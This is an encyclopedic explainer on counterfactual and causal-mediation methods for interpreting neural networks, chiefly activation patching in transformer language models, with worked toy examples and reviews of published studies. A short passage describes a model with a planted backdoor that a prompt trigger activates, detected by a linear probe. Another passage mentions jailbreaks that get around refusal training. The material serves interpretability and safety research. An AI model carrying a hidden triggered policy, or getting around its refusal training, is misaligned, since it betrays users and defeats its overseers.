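# Counterfactual reasoning about the causal effects of neural network components

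## What it means to ask what a network would have done

Counterfactual analysis of neural networks is a group of methods for finding which internal parts of a trained network contribute to its output. A researcher runs the network on some input, runs it again with one internal part set to a different value, and compares the two outputs. This shows what the network would have produced if that part had been different. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, and much of the published work using them concerns transformer language models.

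### The transformer as a fixed computation

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training fixes the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it calculates. After that the same text yields the same probabilities every time, apart from small rounding differences. (Chatbots vary their answers because the software around the model draws the next token at random from these probabilities.)

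The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model often used in these experiments, the vector has 768 entries. It passes through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 Small and 48 in the larger GPT-2 XL, and each layer adds another vector to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It does no processing itself. Layers read from it, meaning they take it as input, and write to it, meaning they add their output to it.

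Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. The attention part consists of several attention heads working side by side. At each position in the text a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted mix of the information there, and adds the result to the residual stream at its own position. Heads are therefore how information gets from one word to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, puts each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The numbers in the middle are the MLP's neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer as two additions, where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ:

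mid(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = mid(ℓ) + MLP(mid(ℓ))

Both papers leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates the algebra without changing the picture much.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of all the results to get probabilities, so the difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If "is" has a logit 3 higher than "are", the model gives "is" about 20 times the probability, since e³ ≈ 20. This logit difference is the usual metric in the experiments.

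A component is any internal part of a network that a researcher chooses to test, such as a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, or a direction in activation space. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, and GPT-2 XL has 1,200. A component's activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input.

### Seeing a value and setting it

Statisticians describe systems of this kind with structural causal models, which list variables and give each one an equation that computes its value from variables earlier in the list. Researchers have to guess the equations for a patient or an economy, but for a neural network the equations are the program itself. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a network's computation graph as the full causal graph from input to output, by definition.

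An intervention deletes one variable's equation, puts a chosen value in its place, and leaves every other equation alone. The standard notation is do(M = m). The result can differ sharply from what one would expect after merely observing that M equals m, and a network small enough to work out by hand shows why. Suppose the text so far is "The manager" or "The managers", and the next word should be "is" or "are". Let S be +1 for the singular noun and −1 for the plural. The network has three components, A, B and C, and Y is the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are":

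A = S

B = S

C = A

Y = 2A + C

All three components equal +1 whenever the noun is singular and −1 whenever it is plural, and Y is +3 or −3 accordingly. An observer who sees C = −1 can therefore conclude that Y = −3. But if we run the network on "The manager" and set C to −1, A stays at +1 because it comes before C, and Y is 2 − 1 = +1. When the network runs normally, C = −1 always occurs with A = −1, and A causes most of the drop in Y. B also predicts Y perfectly, but changing it has no effect on Y because no later equation contains B.

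Real networks also have components like B, and probing, a popular method, cannot distinguish them from components like A. A probing classifier is a small separate model trained to predict some property, such as whether the noun is singular, from a component's activation. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, researchers have often taken high accuracy to show that a representation is good with respect to the property, or that the information can be read or extracted from it. In the toy network, a probe would score 100 per cent on A, B and C. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports an experiment on trained networks in which a probe recovered a property of the inputs considerably above chance, even though the property was random noise with no bearing on the task. Because networks encode some properties incidentally, probe accuracy is poor evidence about what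 a model relies on.

A researcher can also turn a probe into an intervention. In amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues credit to Elazar and co-workers, one takes the direction w that the probe has learned and removes from the activation h its part along that direction:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The rest of the network then runs on h̃. If performance drops, the model was using the deleted information or something else removed with it. If performance doesn't drop, we can conclude little, because the network may have another copy of the information.

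Reading a network's activations is enough for some purposes, such as detecting unwanted behaviour. The same survey describes work by MacDiarmid and co-workers on a model with a planted backdoor, a hidden policy that a trigger in the prompt switches on. A linear probe separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99 per cent, where chance is 50. Detection needs only a reliable sign of the behaviour, which need not be its cause. But showing that a component produces a behaviour requires an intervention.

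### The "but for" test

An intervention tests for causation in an old sense of the word. David Hume wrote in 1748 that a cause is an object such that "if the first object had not been, the second had never existed". The philosopher David Lewis made this precise in 1973. On his definition, an event E causally depends on an event C if and only if E would have occurred if C had occurred, and E would not have occurred if C had not. Lawyers call the second condition the "but for" test, as in "but for the driver's speed, the accident would not have happened".

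Both conditions matter, because the first can hold without the second. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024), a critique of how interpretability research uses these ideas, gives the example "If I were in Berlin, I would be in Germany". That is true, but someone who is not in Berlin may be in Munich, which is also in Germany, so the second condition fails. Lewis later held that this kind of dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary.

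Applying the test to a network requires two adjustments. First, Lewis's original definition covers events that either happen or don't, but a logit difference can change by different amounts, so researchers measure the size of the change. Second, they have to decide what it means for a component "not to have occurred". An attention head always outputs some vector, and a vector of zeros is also an output, so they must specify what value the component would have had instead. Researchers use both zeros and averages, to study somewhat different questions. The choice closest to the everyday sense of the counterfactual is the value the same component takes on a different, carefully matched input.

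The notation for this is short. Let x be the original prompt, the input whose behaviour needs explaining, and x' the alternative prompt. Then:

- Y(x) is the output measure, here the logit difference, when the network runs on x.
- M(x) is the activation of component M when the network runs on x.
- Y(x, M(x')) is the output measure when the network runs on x but with M set to the activation it has on x'.

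Setting M to the value it already has changes nothing, so Y(x, M(x)) = Y(x). In Y(x, M(x')), the network reads x, but M is set to the value it takes on x'. This combination may not occur on any actual prompt. For example, the text may have a singular noun while M has the value it takes for a plural one.

### Activation patching in three runs

The procedure that computes Y(x, M(x')) is activation patching. Mueller explains it with the manager sentence, and it takes three runs.

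1. Run the network on the alternative prompt, "The managers", and save the activation M(x').
2. Run it on the original prompt, "The manager", and record Y(x).
3. Run it on "The manager" again. When the calculation reaches M, overwrite M's activation with the saved one and let everything after it proceed normally. Record Y(x, M(x')).

The effect of the patch is Y(x, M(x')) − Y(x). In the third run whatever comes before M keeps its original value, and so do components in parallel with it. Whatever comes after M and reads its output gets recomputed. In the toy network, whose numbers are of course invented, the runs come out like this:

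| Run | A | B | C | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The manager" | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| "The managers" | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| "The manager", A patched | −1 | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| "The manager", B patched | +1 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| "The manager", C patched | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Patching A changes Y by −6 and completely reverses the preference. Part of this effect goes through C, which drops to −1 when A is patched. Patching B has no effect, so B fails the "but for" test, regardless of how well a probe could read it. Patching C changes Y by −2, which leaves "is" more likely, but by a factor of about 2.7 (e¹) instead of 20. C therefore fails the "but for" test if we measure only which verb is more likely, but it does contribute to how strongly the network prefers that verb. Findings about a component always depend on the measure, and a yes-or-no measure can hide a real contribution.

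The two prompts should differ only in the thing under study. *Week 5*, Northeastern's university course notes on the technique, recommends pairs like "France" and "Germany" and warns against pairing "France" with "The United States of America". The longer name shifts every later token to a new position, so the saved activations no longer line up with the positions where they have to be inserted.

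Papers are easy to misread because their conventions vary. Many authors call one prompt clean and the other corrupted. Some patch from the corrupted run into the clean one, as above, to see what breaks. The Northeastern notes mostly patch in the other direction. They put activations from "The capital of France is" into a run on "The capital of Germany is" and check whether the answer changes from Berlin to Paris. Sign conventions also differ. Barez and colleagues subtract the patched result from the unpatched one, so a component that supports the behaviour gets a positive score.

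In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) ran the agreement experiment on individual neurons in several sizes of GPT-2. They used 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures, some with the verb right after its subject ("The athlete confuses") and others with words in between ("The mother behind the cars approves"). For each prompt, they divided the probability of the originally wrong verb form by that of the right one. For a singular subject, the logarithm of this ratio is the logit difference above with the sign reversed. When subject and verb were adjacent, switching the noun between singular and plural, with no patching, multiplied the ratio by an average of 1,000 to 5,000, depending on the model. They then kept the original sentence and set single neurons to the values those neurons would have had with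 the switched noun.

Finlayson and colleagues examined the 5 per cent of neurons with the largest effects in each layer and found two patterns. When the verb was next to the subject, the effects kept growing towards the top of the network. When even one word separated them, the effects peaked at the bottom and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. They take this as a sign of two separate mechanisms for agreement, which is reasonable, though effect sizes by layer do not show what either mechanism does. Their control is more clear-cut. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the effects were tiny at the bottom layer and close to zero above it, so the pattern comes from training and not from the architecture. The same analysis of attention heads gave no consistent result.

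Patching one component at a time produces a list of components that matter. To explain how they work together, researchers look for a circuit, which is a subgraph of the computation graph that they claim carries out a particular behaviour. The standard example comes from Elhage and colleagues, who studied small transformers with only attention layers. Given a sequence like A B C A B, such a network can predict C using two heads, neither of which could do so alone. The first head writes information about each token into the next position, so the position of C contains information about the B before it. The second head, in the following layer, operates at the second B. It finds the position containing that information and raises the logit of the token there, which is C.

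### From epidemiology to language models

The mathematics came from medicine and statistics. James Robins and Sander Greenland in 1992, and Judea Pearl in 2001, worked out how to divide a treatment's effect into an indirect effect, which passes through an intermediate variable called the mediator, and a direct effect, which does not. In Pearl's example, a drug gives patients headaches, the headaches lead them to take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The problem is to work out how much of the outcome is due to the drug itself and how much is due to the aspirin.

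Neural network researchers worked without such tools for a long time. Mueller and colleagues trace the practice of looking inside networks back to 1986, when Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, and checked a trained network by inspecting every weight and activation. Networks soon grew too large for that. Researchers turned to visualisation, and by the late 2010s probing had become the main way to study language models. *Under the Hood* (2018) was an early step towards intervention. In this study of subject-verb agreement in recurrent networks, an architecture older than the transformer, Giulianelli and co-workers trained probes on a network's activations and then used the probes to alter those activations while the network ran.

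*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced mediation analysis to the study of neural language models. In its analogy, a neuron is like the aspirin, because the input affects it and it affects the output. The paper studied gender bias. In its worked example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "she" with a probability of 22.4 per cent and "he" with 3.1 per cent. When "man" replaced "nurse", the probability of "she" was 2.4 per cent and that of "he" was 31.5 per cent. Vig and colleagues then kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave individual neurons and attention heads the values they would have had with "man". A small part of the network accounted for much of the effect. The agreement study used the same method a year later, and work on circuits extended it from single components to whole subgraphs.

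A 2026 survey by Mueller and colleagues in *Computational Linguistics* sorts the literature by the kind of mediator each study picks. A model has few enough layers that a researcher can test them all, but each layer does too many things for the result to explain much. Neurons and attention heads are smaller and can still be listed, though a large model has a great many and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A growing share of the work uses directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of neurons. Directions tend to be easier to interpret, but they can't be listed, so researchers have to train an additional tool to find them, and what it finds may not be faithful to the original model.

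## Interventions and counterfactuals: what rerunning a network can settle

A patched run shows how the output changes when one component changes. Researchers often describe the result as what the model "would have done", and how accurate that description is depends on the kind of causal question being asked. Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level is not enough on its own to answer a question at a higher level.

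### Pearl's three levels

An association is a pattern in data collected without intervening, for example that people who take aspirin tend to have headaches. Giving aspirin to a random half of the volunteers in a trial is an intervention. A counterfactual question is about how a single past case would have turned out if something had been different. Suppose Anna took an aspirin yesterday and her headache went away. Would it have gone away without the aspirin? The trial can't answer this, because it measures how often aspirin works and not whether it worked for Anna.

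*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on matching interpretability claims to their evidence, uses refusal as its running example. Chat models learn in training to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to get around this.

**Association.** A researcher labels prompts by whether the model refused or complied, then checks whether a layer's activation h predicts the label, meaning that p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal). If it does, refusal is decodable from that layer. As with any probe result, this doesn't show that the layer computes refusal.

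In an intervention, the researcher overwrites an activation h with a chosen value h̃ and compares p(refusal | do(h = h̃)) with the ordinary refusal rate. A difference is evidence that changing h changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that h is the model's refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks.

To ask a counterfactual question, the researcher takes one prompt x₀ on which a jailbreak succeeded, with its activation h₀ and harmful answer y₀, and asks what value of h would have made the model refuse. A correct answer supports a claim about only this forward pass (this one run from input to output), so claims about other prompts require separate evidence.

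The last two levels differ because effects on individual prompts can cancel out in an average. Suppose patching a component raises a refusal score by 2 on one prompt and lowers it by 2 on another. The average effect is zero, the same as for a component that does nothing.

### The fundamental problem of causal inference

Medicine mostly has to live with averages. A patient who took drug A cannot also be the patient who took drug B instead, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. This is the fundamental problem of causal inference, which Vig and colleagues credit to Holland's work of 1986. They hold that it does not arise for neural networks, because a researcher can produce the model's output under any intervention on the same input. They make the point in a few lines. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

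1. The effect of a change on a single case is the difference between the outcome of that case with the change and its outcome without it.
2. For a patient, only one of these outcomes ever happens.
3. A trained network's parameters stay the same from run to run, and one run leaves nothing behind that affects the next.
4. The same input and the same internal settings always give the same output.
5. A researcher can set any component to any value and leave every other equation alone.

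A researcher can therefore obtain the outcomes with and without the intervention for the same case and subtract one from the other. The difference is the effect in that case, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate it from other cases.

Premise 3 is true of an ordinary language model as long as nobody retrains it. Premise 5 requires access to the model's internals, so it fails for outsiders who can only send prompts to a company's server. Premise 4 holds for logits, apart from rounding, but fails for randomly sampled text. Most patching experiments measure logits or probabilities, and the argument looks sound for those.

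Joshi and colleagues are much more cautious, though. They write that counterfactual claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision", and they place activation patching at the level of intervention. They reason from Pearl's recipe for answering a counterfactual question, which they apply to a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The question is what the model would have produced if layer 5 had taken the activation it has on "The Colosseum is in".

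1. *Abduction*: work out from the observed run which background factors explain this particular case.
2. *Action*: set layer 5 to its Colosseum value.
3. *Prediction*: compute the new output with the background factors held fixed.

Joshi and colleagues say that patching carries out the action but lacks the structural model that abduction and prediction require. But a transformer's program is its structural model, and its logits depend only on the prompt and the parameters. The researcher has both, so there is nothing left to infer by abduction. The gap would be serious for a patient, whose background factors include genes, diet and the state of the disease. The patched run performs the prediction step by keeping the prompt and the parameters fixed and carrying the change forward. If "Rome" gets the top logit in that run, then it would have got the top logit had layer 5 taken its Colosseum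 value, and checking this requires no further supervision.

Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching coincides with counterfactual conditioning in transformers. By the reasoning above, the two coincide whenever the variables are the network's own activations and the output involves no randomness. Joshi and colleagues also define a set of components as necessary on a single prompt if setting it to zero would have changed the output, and they say that testing this needs a structural model. Under the same conditions, it can be tested with two runs, one with the network unchanged and one with those components set to zero.

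### Claims that a rerun leaves open

Their doubts matter more when a claim covers more than one input, one component and one value. Even the refusal question does, because answering it means identifying *which* change would have caused a refusal. The small network from the previous section has the same difficulty. It had C = A and Y = 2A + C, with Y = +3 on "The manager", which favors "is" over "are". Setting A to −1 gives Y = −3, which favors "are". Leaving A at +1 and setting C to −3 gives Y = −1, which also favors "are". Rerunning the network confirms that each change works, but it gives no reason to call either one *the* change that would have reversed the preference.

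Claims about concepts need more than a rerun as well. The Colosseum activation contains whatever layer 5 has computed about the Colosseum, which may include the city, the country, its age and the fact that it is a ruin. Moving the whole activation into another run shows only the combined effect of this information, so a researcher needs separate evidence connecting part of the activation to location before claiming that the *location* made the difference. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about steering, in which a researcher adds a direction to the activations to make the model more likely to refuse, for example. Steering may work reliably even if the direction mixes several concepts.

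Rerunning a network on 100 prompts settles only those 100 cases, and any conclusion about another prompt assumes that it works like the others. Researchers can test any prompt they have, but they can't test the ones nobody has thought of, which matter most for refusal. Reruns also don't show that a mechanism is unique. In a toy network from the forum post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, patching identified one best set of nodes, but all the tested ways of wiring those nodes together scored the same.

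Vig and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues mostly address different claims. Vig and colleagues are right that a rerun gives the exact effect of a given change on a given input, and Joshi and colleagues are right that this doesn't establish what a concept does or how the model behaves on other inputs. They do disagree about whether patching a single prompt counts as a counterfactual. The argument from rerunning is stronger on that question, provided the output is deterministic.

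### When the model draws its text at random

A chatbot samples its text at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "My favorite color is blue. It is the color of the sea." Suppose we want to know how the answer would have continued if the model had said "purple". If we replace the word and let the model carry on, it might continue "Thanks for asking." But it might also do that after "blue" if it had to write the rest again, so the new ending may come from new random draws rather than from the change of colour. A counterfactual has to keep the original draws. In the paper's illustration, the model then goes on to say that purple is the colour of lavender.

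Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every token and restore it at the same position in the rerun. Reusing only the random seed, the number that starts the generator's sequence, wouldn't give each position its original draw. The rerun begins partway through the answer, so the first draw in the sequence would go to a later token than it did originally.

They also have to specify how a draw becomes a token. For this they use the Gumbel-max trick, which *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019), by Oberst and Sontag, had turned into a causal model for use in reinforcement learning. Each token in the vocabulary gets its own random number U, and the sampler picks the token with the highest total of logit plus U. The numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, for which

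P(U ≤ u) = exp(−e^(−u)).

With this distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model assigns it. All the randomness comes from the U values, so once they are fixed, the model and the prompt determine the text.

Usually nobody has saved the random numbers used to sample a text. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) therefore draw numbers that could have produced the observed text. Suppose a model has three possible tokens to follow the prompt "The Louvre is in". The logits are 2 for "Paris", 1 for "Rome" and 0 for "London", which gives probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent, and the model writes "Paris". Someone then edits the model so that the logit of "Rome" rises to 2, and the probabilities become 47, 47 and 6 per cent. The counterfactual question is what the edited model would have written on that occasion.

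1. Draw the winning total, the one for "Paris", from a Gumbel distribution shifted up by log(e² + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 2.41. Say it comes out at 3.0.
2. Draw a total for each losing token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit, allowing only values below 3.0. Say these are 1.6 for "Rome" and 0.4 for "London".
3. Subtract the original logits to get the noise, which is 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4.
4. Add this noise to the edited logits and take the highest total.

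The table shows this draw and a second one.

| | Paris | Rome | London | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Edited logit | 2 | 2 | 0 | |
| Draw 1: noise | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Draw 1: original total | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | Paris |
| Draw 1: edited total | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 | Paris |
| Draw 2: noise | 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.3 | |
| Draw 2: original total | 2.5 | 2.1 | −0.3 | Paris |
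| Draw 2: edited total | 2.5 | 3.1 | −0.3 | Rome |

Both sets of noise fit the observed "Paris" but lead to different answers, so the procedure recovers a range of possible noise values, not the actual ones. Over many draws, the edited model would have written "Paris" 70 per cent of the time, "Rome" 30 per cent and "London" never. With the same noise, "London" still scores below "Paris" because neither logit has changed. Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability, meaning that the outcome can switch only to an alternative that has become more likely relative to the observed one. For longer texts, the procedure repeats at every position, with the new text so far as the prefix.

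The answer depends on the assumed sampler. A common alternative lays the probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that range and picks the token where it falls. If the order is Paris, Rome, London, this gives the same result as above. If the order is Paris, London, Rome, the edited model would have written "London" in about 10 per cent of cases and "Rome" in 20 per cent. All these samplers produce the same probabilities, before and after any edit, so counting outputs cannot show which counterfactual is right. Joshi and colleagues are therefore right to be cautious here, at least for text whose sampler and random draws nobody recorded.

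Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel version with a theorem. Suppose a sampler adds independent noise to each token's fixed score and picks the token with the highest total. If the noise has the same distribution for every token and there are more than two tokens, only Gumbel noise gives a language model's usual probabilities. But a sampler need not have that form. Ravfogel and colleagues take it from Thurstone's 1927 model of human choice, describe this as an appeal to precedent, and note that other samplers also satisfy counterfactual stability. According to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), counterfactuals of this kind also always raise the probability of the token that the model actually produced. In the example, the probability of "Paris" rises from 47 per cent in a fresh run of the edited model to 70 per cent in the counterfactual.

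Chatzi and colleagues took answers to 2,000 questions from each of two models with about 8 billion parameters, changed one token in each answer and had the model regenerate the rest. The new endings were closer to the originals when the model reused the original noise than when it used fresh noise. They also changed a sea captain's name from Lyra to Maeve in a story. With the original noise, the story stayed the same for a few sentences, but then Maeve got her lost love back, whereas Lyra had ended up alone. The name change led to the different ending, which a rerun with fresh noise could not have shown.

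In another test, the researchers had Llama 3 8B-Instruct invent census records. The men and women in these records had the same median income. When the researchers switched a person's sex and kept the noise fixed, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. Comparing the two medians would not have revealed this. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the technique to student writing. It reuses the noise behind a text with a prompt that asks for a different score, so that the new version stays similar to the old one.

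### Side effects of model editing

Ravfogel and colleagues used their method to check how precisely common techniques change a model. They used MEMIT, which replaces a fact by editing weights in the MLPs, to make two separate edits to GPT-2 XL, one placing the Louvre in Rome and the other placing koalas in New Zealand. They also tested steering methods meant to make a model more truthful or to change how it represents gender, and instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of following instructions. For each changed model, they had the original model continue 500 five-word openings of Wikipedia sentences for up to 25 tokens, then worked out what the changed model would have written with the same noise.

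The openings had little to do with the edits, so a precise edit should have left the continuations almost unchanged. MEMIT came closest, with an edit distance (roughly the share of the text that differs) of 10 to 15 per cent. The other techniques changed more. After instruction tuning, a man whom Llama 3 had described as an Egyptian weightlifter became a squash player. Ravfogel and colleagues note that some of the differences accumulate, because once one token differs, every later token has a different prefix. A small shift in the probabilities can therefore lead to a large edit distance. But counterfactual stability favours the original tokens, so a less stable sampler would probably have shown even larger differences.

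They also looked at 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. The edit often changed more than the city. For example, a sentence saying that Bernard le Gendre had established the Louvre in Paris in 1308 became one saying that Pope Hadrian had done so in Rome in 1108. The edited model may have picked up an unintended association between Rome and popes. About 55 per cent of the counterfactual sentences put the museum in Rome, and the other 45 per cent kept it in Paris. The 45 per cent is not the edit's failure rate, because the method makes the observed "Paris" more likely to survive. How often the edit fails is a question about an intervention, and one would answer it by sampling afresh from the edited model.

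### Changing a concept instead of a component

A researcher who wants to know the effect of a concept, such as gender or the quality of the food in a review, has to decide what counts as changing it. When Vig and colleagues replaced "nurse" with "man", they changed the gender cue but also removed the occupation. They could observe both outputs exactly, but it's less clear that gender alone caused the difference.

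One solution is to have people write the alternative text. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, started from 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked crowdworkers to rewrite them as if one thing about the visit had been different: the food, the service, the ambiance or the noise. With the rewrites, the collection came to 15,089 texts. In their simplified illustration, the original is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", with four stars out of five. Making the lobster terrible and leaving the rest alone brings it down to two. The effect of the concept on a model's prediction is then

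N(edited review) − N(original review),

where N is the model's vector of scores for the possible star ratings.

The model's output on a rewritten review can be computed exactly, but the rewrite itself is a guess, because nobody can observe what the same diner would have written after a worse lobster. The fundamental problem of causal inference therefore still applies to the diner, though not to the network. Abraham and colleagues account for this in theory by defining the effect as an average over all the reviews that might have resulted, but in practice they use one rewrite at a time.

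They used the collection to test methods that estimate a concept's effect without a rewritten text. As a baseline, they replaced the rewrite with another real review that had the desired combination of qualities. Most of the methods did no better than this baseline, which showed that a plausible explanation method could fail when researchers had a way to check it. The methods and models dated from 2022 or earlier, so newer ones may perform differently.

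Two of the methods altered the model's internal representation instead of the text. CausaLM, which Feder and co-workers introduced in 2020, trains the language model further so that the concept can no longer be read from its representation, while keeping information about other concepts that might be mixed up with it. It therefore compares two models with different parameters rather than rerunning the same network. The other method uses the same projection step as amnesic probing. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied this step to BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words, and found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered for the model's task.

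Removing a concept and changing it are different counterfactuals. Suppose a review says the food was good. Deleting all trace of food quality from the activations shows roughly how the model would rate a review that doesn't mention food quality, but not how it would rate one that calls the food bad.

More recent work tries to learn from pairs of texts which parts of an activation belong to which concept. One such method, the sparse shift autoencoder (Joshi et al., 2025), uses the differences in activations between two texts when an unknown number of concepts have changed. Under certain assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. The pairs must vary enough, though. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method cannot separate them, and a researcher who intervenes on what it finds will change both.

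## Total, direct and indirect effects

A change to the input can affect a network's output by several routes at once, and patching a component measures the part of the effect that passes through that component. The definitions of total, direct and indirect effects come from Pearl's drug example, in which the drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, the online copy of Pearl's 2001 paper) shows that "the effect of the drug" can mean several things, depending on who is asking.

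Someone deciding whether to approve the drug needs its total effect, which is how much better patients do with it than without it, when they take whatever aspirin they would take in each case. A manufacturer that has found a way to remove the side effect needs the natural direct effect, which compares treated with untreated patients while keeping each patient's aspirin intake at what it would be without the drug. The natural indirect effect is the change in patients' condition due to the extra aspirin alone, when nobody gets the drug but each patient takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

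A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin during treatment needs a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of the drug when every patient takes the same prescribed dose of aspirin. Each dose has its own controlled direct effect, which can differ from the natural direct effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only while on the drug, and whom the drug helps only when combined with aspirin. The natural direct effect for this patient is zero, because the patient takes no aspirin when off the drug, and the drug does nothing at that aspirin level. The drug does work when aspirin is fixed at an ordinary dose, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is not zero.

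Indirect effects have no controlled version. Fixing the aspirin dose blocks the route through aspirin, but there is no variable we could fix to block only the direct route.

Natural effects are hard to measure in people because an ordinary trial doesn't show how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if given the drug. In a neural network, we can measure the equivalent value by running the network again under the other condition.

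### The same effects in a network

The change of prompt from x to x' takes the place of the drug, and component M takes the place of the aspirin. The effects are then:

- Total effect: Y(x') − Y(x)
- Natural direct effect: Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x)
- Natural indirect effect: Y(x, M(x')) − Y(x)
- Controlled direct effect at the value m: Y(x', m) − Y(x, m)

The three-run patching procedure computes the natural indirect effect. For the natural direct effect, the network runs on the alternative prompt while M keeps its value from the original prompt.

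In the toy network, where C = A and Y = 2A + C, changing "The manager" to "The managers" has a total effect of −6. With C as the mediator, the natural indirect effect is −2. The natural direct effect is −4, because Y falls from 3 to −1 when A drops to −1 and C stays at +1. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect here.

### Two indirect effects for each pair of prompts

They add up because the toy network is linear. Pearl's patient is not. If recovery counts as 1 and no recovery as 0, the four possible outcomes are:

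| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0 | 0 |
| Drug | 0 | 1 |

When the reference is no treatment, the total effect of the drug is +1, because the patient also takes aspirin and recovers. But the natural direct effect (drug without aspirin) and the natural indirect effect (aspirin without the drug) are both 0. When the reference is treatment, the total effect of stopping is −1, and withdrawing only the drug or only the aspirin also gives −1. The indirect effect through aspirin is therefore 0 or −1 for the same patient, depending on the reference condition.

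Pearl's identity connects the two directions. Writing x → x' for the change from x to x',

total effect (x → x') = natural direct effect (x → x') − natural indirect effect (x' → x).

The direct effect is Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x), and the indirect effect of the reverse change is Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x'). Subtracting the second from the first leaves Y(x') − Y(x), which is the total effect. For the patient, this is 0 − (−1) = 1. In a linear system, reversing the change only flips the sign of the indirect effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

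A single patched run, which yields Y(x', M(x)), gives the direct effect when compared with Y(x) and the reverse indirect effect when compared with Y(x'). Four runs per component, one on each prompt and one patched run in each direction, are enough to compute the total, direct and indirect effects both ways. A statement such as "this head accounts for 40 per cent of the effect" is therefore incomplete without the reference prompt.

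### One name for two quantities

Interpretability researchers call the two patched runs noising and denoising. Noising puts a value from x' into a run on x, and denoising puts a value from x into a run on x'. Authors disagree about which one gives the "natural indirect effect".

The disagreement started in statistics. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland called one of their quantities the "pure direct effect", and Pearl adopted the definition but renamed it "natural". For the indirect effect, some later writers kept "pure" for the quantity that Pearl calls natural and used "natural" for the other indirect effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) follows this later convention. It also uses the alternative prompt as the baseline, whereas Vig and colleagues used the original prompt.

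| Network reads | M comes from | Usual name | Pearl's term, starting from the prompt that the network reads | Term in Vaidvanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | x' | Noising | Natural indirect effect of x → x' | Natural indirect effect, with the sign reversed |
| x' | x | Denoising | Natural indirect effect of x' → x | Pure indirect effect |

So the two differences cancel out, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues use "natural indirect effect" for the same run as Vig and colleagues. But if the alternative prompt is the baseline in Pearl's formula, that name refers to the denoising run. Mueller and colleagues drop "natural" and use "indirect effect" for the unpatched output minus the patched one, wherever the substitute value comes from. The safest way to read these papers is to ignore the name and check which prompt the network is given during the patched run.

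### Gender bias in GPT-2

In their gender-bias study, Vig and colleagues measured the output as the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the stereotypical one. This ratio is 3.1/22.4 ≈ 0.14 for "The nurse said that" and 31.5/2.4 ≈ 13.1 for "The man said that". They expressed every effect as a proportional change because the ratios vary widely between sentences. The total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man" is therefore 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6, or about 93.8 without rounding the ratios first. In logits, the same change raises "he" relative to "she" by about 4.6.

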